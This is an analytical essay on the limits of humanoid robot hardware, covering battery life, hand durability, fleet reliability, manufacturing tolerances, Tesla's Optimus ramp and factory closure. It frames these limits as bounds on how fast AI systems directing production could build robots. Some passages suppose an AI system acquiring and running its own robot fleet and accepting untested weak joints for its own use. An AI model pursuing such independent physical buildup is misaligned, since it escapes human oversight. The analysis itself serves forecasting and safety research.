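A robot's running time is its usable battery energy divided by its average power. UBTECH says full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). The company was answering criticism of the battery in its own U1 robot, so it had a reason to present short running times as normal. If a humanoid carries 2 kilowatt-hours and can use 90 per cent of it, it would draw an average of 450 to 900 watts over that running time.

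UBTECH launched a factory humanoid, the Walker S3, on 29 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries*, it weighs 59.3 kg and works eight-hour shifts on two batteries, which can be changed in 30 seconds while the robot stays on. An eight-hour shift need not mean eight hours on one charge, although TechNode's headline is *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). Running for eight hours on one charge at 600 watts would take 4.8 kilowatt-hours of usable energy. Batteries that store about 200 watt-hours per kilogram would then weigh 24 kg, about 40% of the robot's weight.

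The battery also has to fit inside the torso. It must supply short bursts of power to dozens of motors and the computer at the same time, according to *Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026). A battery that stores enough energy for a shift may still be unable to deliver it fast enough when the robot catches its balance while holding a heavy box.

Short running time is a minor problem in a factory, where batteries can be changed quickly. A 30-second change every two hours takes 0.4 per cent of the working day. UBTECH rates each battery for 3,000 charges. A robot that works round the clock on two-hour charges needs 4,380 charges a year, so it wears out about one and a half batteries a year. The factory needs chargers and spare batteries, which are easy to buy. A running time of two to four hours is a much tighter limit at a mine or on a building site, where the nearest charger may be far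 away.

### Why hands are difficult

A robot hand needs many joints in a small space, and smaller motors give less torque for their weight. Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its weight to an eighth, but with the same current per square millimetre of copper, its torque falls to about a sixteenth.

Pei describes several ways around this. Putting a small motor and gearbox in every joint makes the hand easy to control and simulate, but the fingers are fairly weak and have little room to shed heat. Rigid links let one motor move several joints, which makes the hand strong and cheap, but the joints can't move separately. Cable tendons let the large motors sit in the forearm, but the cables stretch, rub and go slack. Many of the newest expensive hands combine tendons with small motors in the palm, and these hands are the most complicated to maintain.

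Makers of these hands have mostly settled on 20 to 22 separately driven joints. Pei cites a study by the electronics company Xiaomi of 1,827 factory procedures, in which hands with 17 to 21 such joints achieved 15 to 38 per cent more stable grasps than hands with 6 to 15. This evidence is not neutral, because Xiaomi makes a 21-joint hand. Pei also cites a review of 125 research papers, which concluded that copying the human hand does not help a robot turn objects over in its fingers.

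Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares robot hands with human ones. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, while the Shadow, a well-known research hand, can carry 4 kg. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one made by the Chinese company Unitree has 94 sensors. Newer hands have narrowed both gaps. Xiaomi's has 1,500 touch-sensing points, and Linkerbot rates one of its hands for 30 kg, though that figure is for the whole hand. The fingertips of two other advanced hands in Pei's survey press with 15 to 20 newtons, the weight of 1.5 to 2 kg, and an open-source hand that can perform every standard type of grasp presses with only about 2 newtons.

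### How long hands last

Pei calls durability "the first deployment bottleneck". The most alarming evidence comes from *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. A robot company employee, quoted under a false name, told the paper that some hands from the supplier Inspire Robots broke after about 50 lifts of roughly 5 kg. A pair costs just under 10,000 yuan, so each lift would have cost nearly 200 yuan. Inspire replied that the case was exceptional and that its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load.

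In the same article, Dong Qinpeng of Geek+, which makes warehouse robots, gives less extreme figures. A warehouse robot picks up 8,000 to 10,000 objects a day, and the hands of leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, so they would wear out in one to two months. These are simple hands with few joints. In National Business Daily's *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月* (2026), Zhang Zhengtao, who chairs a company that makes hands with many joints and touch sensors, says such hands cost well over 100,000 yuan and last between a few weeks and three months in continuous industrial work.

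Both men were promoting new hands that are supposed to solve the problem, so they had an interest in describing it as serious. Pei also warns that a cycle rating can't predict when a hand will need replacing unless the test's loads and definition of failure match those of the job.

Most published tests of robot hands end before anything breaks, so they don't show how long the hands last. The ORCA researchers stopped after 2,250 grasps in two and a half hours because they considered that sufficient, though Pei credits the hand with 10,000 cycles. *Design and Validation of an Antagonistic Tendon-Driven Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) reports that one finger moved 5,400 times in three hours without failing. The prototype in *PHD-Hand* (2026) has run for about 200 hours in total, but never for more than two hours at a time, and its designers have not yet studied its durability rigorously.

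A test without failures sets only a loose lower limit on a finger's average life. If a finger is equally likely to fail on every cycle and lasts 1,800 cycles on average, the chance that it survives 5,400 cycles is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A three-hour test of 5,400 cycles without a failure therefore rules out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, only fingers that last less than 1,800 cycles on average. In Dong's warehouse, 1,800 grasps is about five hours' work. The finger may well last a hundred times longer, but the test is too short to show that.

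*Aero Hand Open* (2026) reports the longest of these academic tests. A printed hand that costs $314 opened and closed more than 400,000 times in over 90 hours, and no cable failed. This is impressive for the price, although opening and closing a hand wears it less than lifting 5 kg does.

Makers publish little data on durability. Pei's table of 21 commercial hands gives a cycle life for only two, both "300k+" as claimed by the maker. Data on whole robots are also hard to find. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes more than 1,250 hours of work by the American company's Figure 02 humanoid. The forearm failed more often than any other part because three joints and their electronics shared a tight space that was hard to cool. Figure calls the failures "minimal", which is too vague to give a failure rate. Over 1,250 hours, two failures would mean one every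 625 hours, and ten would mean one every 125.

If hands last two months, 10,000 humanoids doing warehouse work year-round would wear out 120,000 hands a year. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant could make that many humanoids in a year. Market researchers whom Pei cites forecast sales of about 70,000 hands in China in 2026. This comparison assumes the heaviest use, but it shows how quickly repairs could use up parts that an AI system directing production would otherwise put into new robots.

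### Keeping fifty robots running

A robot's availability is the share of time in which it works:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + repair time)

Suppose that a humanoid works for 500 hours on average before it fails and that a repair takes 10 hours. Its availability is 500 ÷ 510, or about 98 per cent. But if a production line needs 50 such robots at once, and they fail independently, all 50 work only (500 ÷ 510)⁵⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the time.

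Spare robots help a great deal if they can step in immediately.

| Robots available to the line | Share of time in which at least 50 work |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37% |
| 51 | 74% |
| 52 | 92% |
| 53 | 98% |

Three spare robots for a fleet of 50, or 6 per cent, are enough to make the line about as dependable as a single robot, provided somebody starts each repair at once. With 50 robots, one fails roughly every ten hours, so a single repair bench would be busy almost all the time and broken robots would queue. The factory needs at least two benches, with people or capable machines to staff them. Spares also help less if the failures share a cause. A bad batch of gears or a faulty software update can stop 20 robots in the same week.

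A buffer is a stock of half-finished products between two stations, and it lets one station stop without stopping the next. If the line makes 30 units an hour, a buffer has to hold 300 units to cover a ten-hour repair. If a spare robot takes over within ten minutes, five units are enough.

Repairing robots faster helps as much as making them stronger. Zhang's company says the tendons in its new hand can be changed in three minutes. If every failure in the example were a worn tendon, and each repair took three minutes instead of ten hours, 50 robots without any spares would all be working 99.5 per cent of the time. Someone still has to do the repairs, though. According to TechSpot, UBTECH's Walker S2 needs a person to swap its hands even when it is only changing tasks.

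Factory customers care more about reliability than about how many joints a robot has. Rachel Tan of the Shenzhen Robotics Association says that factory managers judge robots by uptime and reliability, and that ordinary robotic arms usually beat humanoids on both. Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, told Yicai that customers want a robot to work from the day it arrives, like a new car. After AgiBot's robots entered a tablet factory in December 2025, its engineers found and fixed dozens of unexpected problems.

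Customers and suppliers have yet to agree on what counts as durable. The anonymous employee in Yicai's article considers a hand durable if it survives 10,000 uses, which is one day's work in Dong's warehouse. Pei thinks that industry will require a million cycles, which is only 100 to 125 days of such work. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the American company Agility Robotics, describes the barrier for skilled hands as "production-grade reliability at scale" in Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*. Competition among Chinese suppliers is making hands cheaper, but Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that developers still have to show that the hands do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost.

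### Bodies or control software?

Despite these hardware problems, many people in the industry think software is what holds robots back today. SigmaLive's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation from August 2026, quotes executives and researchers who consider Chinese hardware excellent and the robots' intelligence poor. A staff member at a UBTECH-run training centre in Liuzhou said the robots do simple tasks at 20 per cent of a human's speed or output and might catch up in two to three years. In Global Neighbours' *In Depth*, Chen Jianyu, founder of the robot company Robot Era, ranks AI model design as the most important concern, followed by data and then hardware.

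A company that sells robots has little reason to call its own hardware weak. But one Reuters finding is hard to explain by hardware. A robot may do a task correctly at the workstation where it trained and then fail when the lighting, the angle or the object changes, even though its body is the same.

Cotra, who also leans towards software as the main problem, would like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows; otherwise, nobody yet knows how to build one, and making more robots would not help. Lee doubts that steel and plastic can match some properties of a body, such as a finger's ability to heal after a cut. But he accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people gave the machines around them bigger knobs. He also thinks breakdowns matter less on a small scale,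 because an AI system that needed only a thousand robots could tolerate weekly failures and keep repairing them, while one that had to replace tens of millions of workers could not.

Inference Magazine argues that even with ideal simulations and learning methods, today's robots could not do everything that people do, because their hands are too weak and have too little sense of touch. It lists technologies that might help, such as artificial muscles and electronic skin, from a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency. An AI system could propose new materials for these, but somebody would have to make the materials and test how they hold up after a month of hard use.

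A reader commenting on the essay objects that people learn to operate remote-controlled robots within hours. A very capable AI system should do at least as well, so a robot's body allows at least the work that a person can do with it. This suggests that remote operation is a useful test of the hardware, because the human operator takes the place of the robot's own intelligence.

Trainers in Liuzhou steer humanoid robots with headsets and handheld controllers to record examples for AI models to learn from. According to Reuters, a novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer needs 50. These counts may overstate the limits of the hardware. The robots were the same, so the sixfold improvement came from skill alone, and a training example probably requires a cleaner movement than the task itself.

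The controls also limit what a robot can do. In a user study that Pei cites, operators who controlled the robot through camera-based hand tracking never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type. A control system called DexDirect produced 17 times as many successful demonstrations as one rival and three times as many as another. Differences this large suggest that much of what looks like inadequate hardware is a poor connection between the operator and the robot. An AI system would have a more direct connection, but it too would lack touch signals if the hand had no touch sensors.

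Cotra's explanation fits the present evidence better, because skill and control make such a large difference to what the same robots can do. But the bodies may still not be good enough for continuous work. Today's humanoids work slowly and for few hours, so most of them have had little chance to wear out. Better software would let them work faster and for longer, which would wear them out sooner. A hand that lasts 300,000 cycles would wear out in five months at 2,000 grasps a day, and in one month at 10,000 a day, the rate in Dong's warehouse.

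### What better control can and can't change

Software can reduce heat, impact energy and battery use by changing how a robot moves. If the robot bends its arm and holds the 10 kg load 0.3 m from its shoulder instead of 0.6 m, the torque from the load halves and the heat falls to a quarter. Slowing the arm to half speed just before contact cuts its energy of motion to a quarter, although the robot then gets less done. Avoiding needless steps saves battery power. If average power falls from 600 to 450 watts, the robot runs a third longer.

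Software can also make up for missing sensors, but only if other sensors pick up the signal it needs. In one experiment in Pei's survey, researchers removed 71 of the 92 touch sensors on a Shadow hand, and the hand kept 93 per cent of its performance. Other hands use the pull on their tendons to estimate when they have touched an object and how stiff it is.

Wear is harder to avoid. A robot can grip more gently, and an AI system can replace a tendon between shifts before it snaps, but the tendon still rubs with every grasp. Engineers need better motors, materials or cooling to get more force from a small finger, more torque without overheating and a longer life under load. They can already make gradual progress on each of these, so these problems seem to limit how much work each robot does rather than prevent robots from being used at all.

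An AI system that runs a robot factory can avoid many of these limits by using other machines. An arm bolted to the floor can draw power from the mains and carry a heavy motor. Dong says two-fingered grippers have almost no problem with durability but struggle in a warehouse with a million different products. A factory that makes one model of robot handles far fewer parts, and its designers can shape those parts to suit a gripper. Xiaomi says machines already do 91 per cent of the assembly process at its electric car plant in Beijing. The carmaker Geely told Reuters that robotic arms and driverless vehicles do all the key tasks on its active assembly line.

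Repair is harder to do with fixed machines, because a broken robot can stop anywhere and in any position, and a worn cable may lie behind several other parts. Repair needs a mobile machine with dexterous hands, which are among the parts that wear out soonest.

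## What stands between a working prototype and mass production?

If one person can assemble a small humanoid by hand in three days, the time Chi and colleagues took, twelve people could build 1,000 in a year. An AI system directing production at only that scale could rent a workshop and have workers adjust parts by hand. Building a million a year is harder because the parts have to fit without adjustment and suppliers have to deliver consistent parts every week. Manufacturers call the increase from the first units to full output a ramp.

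### Parts that fit without filing

The builder of a prototype can correct inaccurate parts by hand. Arcadian's builder reams each bearing hole until the bearing sits properly, and a builder whose cover rubs against a gear can file the cover down. These corrections rarely get into the CAD model, so a factory that receives only the files has to discover them again. The factory also has very little time to make them. Tesla's target of 20,000 humanoids a week, reported in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week By 2027* (2026), is one robot every 30 seconds, day and night.

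A factory relies on tolerances, and tolerances add up. Suppose five metal rings are stacked in a slot inside a joint, and each ring is 10 mm thick with a tolerance of 0.05 mm either way. If all five are as thick as the drawing allows, the stack is 50.25 mm thick. A slot of that depth will hold any five rings within tolerance, but the average stack is 50 mm thick, so it has 0.25 mm of play.

All five rings are rarely at their limit together, because thick ones and thin ones partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, centred on 10 mm and follow a bell curve, and the tolerance equals three standard deviations, the tolerance of the stack grows with the square root of the number of rings:

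0.05 × √5 ≈ 0.112 mm

| | Worst case | Statistical case |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the slot | 50.25 mm | 50.112 mm |
| Average play | 0.25 mm | 0.112 mm |
| Stacks too thick for the slot | None | About 1 in 740 |

The factory would have to make every ring accurate to 0.022 mm, more than twice as accurate as before, to get the shallower slot with no misfits. Most manufacturers would rather accept a few misfits. But a robot with nineteen such joints has a 2.5 per cent chance of containing at least one, so a factory making 20,000 robots a week would have to deal with about 500 affected robots each week.

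The statistical argument fails if the errors are no longer centred on zero. Say one lathe cuts all five rings, and its tool wears until the rings come out 0.02 mm too thick on average. About 96 per cent of the rings are still within tolerance. Even if inspectors throw out the rest, nearly 30 per cent of the stacks made from the rings that passed are too thick for the slot.

Software can help a lot with this problem if a gauge measures every ring. It can match thick rings with thin ones, or detect the drift and adjust the lathe. An AI system could do either as soon as it had the measurements, so most of the cost is in the gauges.

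### Moulds, suppliers and inspection

Tooling is the set of moulds, dies and holding fixtures that a factory needs to make one product. A prototype needs little of it. If a robot has 20 different plastic parts and a 3D printer takes five hours to make each one, producing a million robots a year would require about 11,400 printers running nonstop. An injection mould, a steel block with a cavity in the shape of the part, might make one part a minute, so two moulds for each part would be enough.

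A mould for a plastic part takes weeks to make and is hard to change. A toolmaker can thicken the part by cutting more steel from the mould, but to thin it, they must add steel back or make a new mould. Changing a bracket takes one night with a 3D printer, but could take a month once the bracket is made in a mould.

Parts from different suppliers vary in ways that drawings don't cover. Two firms may make a reducer to the same dimensions but fill it with different grease, so that one firm's reducer turns less easily in the cold. A walking program tuned on one firm's reducers may then do worse with the other's. The buyer has to test samples from both firms to find such differences, and test again when either firm changes its process.

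Inspection matters more as the number of parts rises. If one actuator in a thousand is faulty, nearly one Optimus in ten has a fault among the roughly 100 actuators in its two hands. Catching a bad actuator on a bench is much cheaper than taking a finished hand apart. The complete robot also needs a test. If that takes two hours, a factory making 20,000 robots a week has about 240 under test at any moment, but testing doesn't reduce weekly output if there are enough test stands.

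The first robots off a new line are partly an experiment. According to Infobae's *Tesla comienza a fabricar robots Optimus* (2026), early batches let a company find design errors, adjust materials and check whether it can repeat the process consistently. The company then changes the design based on what it learns, while it is still building the line for the old one. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, insansı robotu Optimus için seri üretim bantları kurmaya başladı* reported in October 2025 that Tesla would not freeze the hardware design of Optimus even after production began. This lets Tesla keep improving the robot, but a change to one part may require a new mould and new tests, and the robots already built may need different spares.

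### How many humanoids do factories make now?

Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were produced in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but they do not trust this trend much. Doubling is easy when going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

Market research firms differ on how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. IDC counted nearly 25,000, a rise of 432 per cent, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. Smart Analytics Global's count, reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), was the lowest of the three. Morgan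 Stanley raised its full-year forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

| Firm | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | About 4,700 (from its growth rate) | Nearly 25,000 | Not given |
| Counterpoint Research | About 5,500 (from its growth rate) | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 |
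| Smart Analytics Global | 5,100 | 19,100 | About 60,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | Not given | Not given | 50,000 in China |

The counts differ by almost a third, and the firms also disagree about individual companies. Counterpoint counts about 9,700 AgiBot robots in those six months, while Smart Analytics counts 8,400. The firms may define "humanoid" differently. Smart Analytics has the lowest count but the highest forecast, which would require shipments to more than double in the second half. Counterpoint's forecast would require a rise of only about a quarter.

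A total of 50,000 to 60,000 would be three to four times Epoch's figure for 2025, slightly less than the fourfold growth that doubling every six months would give. How many of these robots do useful work is less clear. Smart Analytics puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent of shipments, but Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment, research and data collection only over the next five years. Both can be right if "commercial" includes robots hired to dance in shopping centres. Those robots don't have to withstand factory shifts, so their makers can ship them well before solving the problems of wear.

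### How long does a factory take to build?

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a humanoid factory in China would take about 6 to 9 months if money were not a constraint, although such projects usually take 10 to 12. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, while converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

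Putting up the factory building is often easier than preparing it for production, which involves installing the machines, proving that each one is accurate enough, developing the process and training the workers. Workers can train during construction, but the machines can't be adjusted until they arrive.

Denain and Rivière estimate the space needed to make 10 million humanoids a year from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' American factory, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 robots a year per square foot. Making 10 million robots a year would then take around 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take 40,000 people, at 2,000 per plant, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

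RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on at least a twelvefold increase that has not happened yet. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, which gives some support to the floor-space figure.

The number of workers is less certain. RoboFab plans for 500 staff, and at that ratio of staff to floor space, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière say only that this is above the range for car plants and ignores economies of scale. Tesla's plans support their lower figure. A company video described by EVWire, an electric vehicle news site, gives targets of a million robots a year and 12,000 jobs for the plant in Fremont, California. At that rate, making 10 million robots a year would mean 120,000 jobs.

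Twelve thousand jobs for a million robots a year is about three working days per robot, at least as long as Chi and colleagues took to build theirs by hand. Optimus is far more complicated than their robot, and Tesla makes many of its parts. Still, Tesla evidently does not expect a factory without people. At that rate, unless robots take over this work, making 10 million humanoids a year would require the cooperation of about 120,000 workers, not counting the people who make the gears.

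### Tesla's Optimus

Few companies are better placed than Tesla to mass-produce a humanoid robot. It has built car factories on three continents, and it planned to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before, partly for its Optimus robot. Its progress is therefore a fair indication of how long it takes to go from a prototype to mass production when a company has money and manufacturing experience.

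Moving Tesla's Optimus robot into mass production has taken much longer than Elon Musk predicted. In April 2024 he said that Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year. Three months later he expected low production for Tesla's own use in 2025 and hoped for high production for other companies in 2026, according to *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024). In January 2025 he said that Tesla would build 10,000 robots that year. A year later, according to the news site Electrek, he admitted that none was doing useful work. By then he had become more cautious, and *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning about the early stages of production. These missed dates reflect Musk's optimism as much as the engineering, so they are a poor measure of how much delay the engineering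 problems caused.

Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that the last cars left the Fremont line in early May 2026 and that Tesla cleared the line for robot production in 46 days. Habertürk's *Tesla Optimus insansı robotu Fremont fabrikasında üretime başladı* dates the first robots to the end of August. eWeek's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026) had reported in April that Tesla planned to start in late July or August, so the company was roughly on schedule, which is unusual for it.

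Tesla went from making cars to making robots at Fremont in less than four months, which is faster than Epoch's range for a conversion, but a company can announce the start of production when only a few robots have come off an unfinished line. In its quarterly update on 21 October, Tesla described the Fremont robots as "the first production-quality bots we've built". The update lists the plant's status as "early ramp" and does not give the number of robots produced, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The German investor article *Tesla Aktie* notes that Tesla had still not published a number by its shareholder meeting on 3 December.

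Musk said in October that reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year, perhaps a little more, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. Most of the equipment for that rate is already in place. The remaining work includes getting about 10,000 components and production details right, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

Production of a robot with thousands of parts ramps up slowly even if nearly everything goes well. Suppose each of 10,000 parts has a 99.99 per cent chance of being in stock and usable on a given day, and the problems are independent. All the parts would then be available on only 37 per cent of days. Large stocks would help, but stockpiling a part is risky when its design may change next month.

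Many of these parts are new. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain", Musk told investors, according to a transcript published by AllMind AI, so Tesla has had to develop suppliers or make the parts itself. In September 2026 it certified three companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce components. Musk told shareholders that Tesla also makes nearly all of the manufacturing equipment, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla therefore doesn't have to wait for other firms' machines, but it has to find the faults in its own. An AI system without an existing industrial company behind it would not have this choice.

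Tesla's managers say the hands remain the hardest part of the robot. Electrek reported that during an earlier redesign, Tesla told suppliers about joint motors that overheated, hands that could carry too little, transmission parts that wore out early and a battery that ran down too soon. The robots Tesla had built by then only moved batteries around a workshop, at less than half the efficiency of human workers. In October 2026, Musk again listed reliability and service life among the unfinished work, which he expects to take until the end of 2027.

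Mass production at Fremont therefore depends partly on a better robot. For now, the line's output goes to what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy, where 10,000 to 20,000 robots are to practise tasks and produce training data. At full speed, the line could build them all in a week. According to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*, Musk told shareholders in December that he expected a useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, and that production at scale was substantially harder than building prototypes.

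### What urgency achieves

Tesla is under commercial pressure, but governments at war have pushed production harder than any company. Denain and Rivière compared how fast the output of several products grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year. The last column gives the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
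|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

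Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times, based on the cases they consider most comparable. These exclude the two extremes, rubber and drones. Production of four-legged robots, for example, now doubles every 10 months, so it grows 2.3-fold a year. With the acceleration, it would grow 3.2- to 5-fold a year.

These records could understate the speed of robot production, because capable robots would be worth more than tanks and because a purpose-built factory isn't always necessary. Drone makers in the war in Ukraine started in small workshops and reached more than 2 million drones a year.

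But the comparison could also be too generous. No private buyer can redirect a whole industry as the wartime American government did, and neither could an AI system acting alone. High growth multipliers are also easy to achieve from a very small base, and they are a poor guide to how long it takes to get started. American synthetic rubber has the fastest growth in the table, yet that industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

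Denain and Rivière apply the wartime records to a scenario in which demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, and get 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate is lower when they count factories and gears instead. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. On this basis they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Their scenario has people running the factories, so it leaves open how much time an AI system could save.

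### Which delays could better decisions shorten?

A factory manager's decisions include what to buy, what order to do the work in and how to program the machines. Evidence on AI agents making these decisions is still limited. Neither the agent that ran a San Francisco shop with human help nor the scheduling software at UBTECH's plant has shown what an AI system would do if a production line was waiting for gears and they arrived slightly oversized.

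An AI system could shorten the time spent making decisions more easily than the time spent waiting for physical work. An AI agent could write to 500 gear makers in an evening and compare their answers by morning, but the chosen firm must still cut and ship sample gears, and somebody must measure them. Similarly, a program for a milling machine may take minutes to write and simulate, but the cutting tool bends a little under load, so an operator has to cut a trial part and correct the program from its measurements.

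| Delay | What better decisions could do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a supplier | Approach hundreds of firms at once | Making and measuring samples |
| Construction | Convert an existing plant, order slow items first | Building work, and concrete that needs about four weeks to reach its rated strength |
| Glue and coatings | Choose a faster type, or a screw | Hours of curing |
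| Shipping | Buy nearby, or pay for air freight | Days by air, weeks by sea |
| Machine programs | Write and simulate them in minutes | Cutting and measuring trial parts |
| Wear tests | Start early and test many parts at once | About seven months for 5,000 hours |

Much of the possible time saving comes from running steps in parallel. Suppose a gear-grinding machine takes 26 weeks to arrive and 10 to install and adjust. Moulds for the joint housings take 10 weeks, trial parts take 2, and a 5,000-hour wear test of the finished joint takes 30. Done one after another, these steps take 78 weeks. If the manager orders the machine and the moulds on the same day, and bought-in gears are good enough for the test joints, the machine is ready after 36 weeks and the wear test ends after 42, so the factory can open 36 weeks sooner.

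A good human manager would overlap these steps too, so an AI system would gain less than that over a well-run company. Its advantage would probably be larger with 10,000 parts than with one joint, because no person can keep track of so many delivery dates and design changes at once. Once the steps overlap as much as they can, better planning saves no more time. In the example, getting the grinding machine a month earlier would make no difference, because the wear test would still end in week 42.

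To go faster, the manager would have to test different parts or test them less. Housings milled from solid metal could be ready in 2 weeks, so the test would end in week 32 and the factory could open in week 36, but the production robots would contain moulded housings that nobody had tested for wear. The factory could also open without waiting for the test, though a company that sells robots would then risk recalls and lawsuits. An AI system that kept the robots for its own use might accept the risk of weak joints, which it would discover in robots already at work.

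## How fast could robot production grow if AI systems ran it?

Good planning can open one factory a few months sooner. Using a factory's robots to help build the next factory could increase production much more, because the growth would compound. Two factories would build two more, and those four would build another four. How far this can go depends on closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make.

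### How much of itself can a factory make?

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s. His machine had a constructor, which builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and a copier, which duplicates the instructions. If the instructions describe the machine itself, it builds a second machine and gives it a copy of the instructions, so the second can build a third. In his early version, the machine floated among ready-made parts and only had to find and join them, whereas a real factory's parts must be made from raw materials such as ore and oil.

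In 1980 a NASA summer study tried to include the mining and refining. Its engineers sketched a factory for the Moon that would start from about 100 tonnes of equipment, dig up and refine lunar soil, and build a copy of itself in about a year. Nobody has built such a factory, and even in the design, complicated items such as electronics would still come from Earth, since they weigh little and are very hard to make.

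The Japanese company FANUC has come closer than most companies to having robots build robots. Its robots have made other robots since 2001, reportedly about 50 a day, in a plant that can run for up to 30 days without supervision. But the plant depends on outside suppliers for metal and chips, and on people to design the robots and maintain the line, so its closure is low despite its high automation. The same is probably true of UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, where robots carry parts that other companies made.

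Incomplete closure caps output. Suppose a robot weighs 60 kg and the system makes 95 per cent of it by weight, so the other 3 kg must come from outside. If outside suppliers provide 3,000 tonnes of those goods a year, the system can make at most 1 million robots a year, however many factories it has. At 99 per cent closure, each robot needs only 0.6 kg from outside, and the same supply raises the cap to 5 million. The last column of the table shows how soon a system would reach each cap if it started at 50,000 robots a year and doubled its output every year.

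| Closure by weight | Outside goods per robot | Cap on yearly output | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 kg | 500,000 | 3.3 years |
| 95% | 3 kg | 1 million | 4.3 years |
| 99% | 0.6 kg | 5 million | 6.6 years |
| 99.9% | 0.06 kg | 50 million | 10 years |

Going from 95 to 99 per cent is a great engineering achievement, but it allows only 2.3 more years of growth at this pace. After that, robot output can grow only as fast as the outside supply.

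Weight is a crude measure of closure, however. A full-sized 60 kg humanoid contains 4 kg of magnets, nearly 7 per cent of its weight, so a system that buys its magnets can't reach 95 per cent closure. Chips weigh so little that a system that makes everything else could be more than 99 per cent closed by weight, yet it couldn't produce a working robot if nobody would sell it chips.

Wear makes the cap tighter. If each robot's hands contain 1 kg of the outside goods and last two months, every working robot needs 6 kg of those goods a year for replacements. The yearly 3,000 tonnes would then keep at most 500,000 robots in service, with nothing left over for new ones, so it would limit the size of the whole fleet as well as yearly output.

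### Ten times the output from human workers

Most growth models leave out these problems by assuming complete closure at some point. In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in three stages. AI systems first direct human workers. Robots then replace the workers, and factories can build more factories without people. Much later, very small machines build things faster than any factory could.

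Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. According to Forethought's forum summary, this could happen within a few years. The estimate multiplies three gains. Output doubles if ordinary workers become about as productive as the best ones, who produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm. It triples if every firm becomes as well run as the top firms. It doubles again if people who lose office jobs to AI take up manual work. Together these gains multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

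I would be wrong to treat these gains as separate.

A top firm may do well partly because it already employs the best workers or has better machines, in which case the multiplication counts some of the gain twice. Twice as many workers also need twice as many machines, unless the added workers use the existing ones on a second shift. A tenfold increase therefore looks like a generous estimate for the first few years. Building even ten times the 50,000 humanoids forecast for China in 2026 would use up the world's present output of planetary reducers.

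### How soon could robots double?

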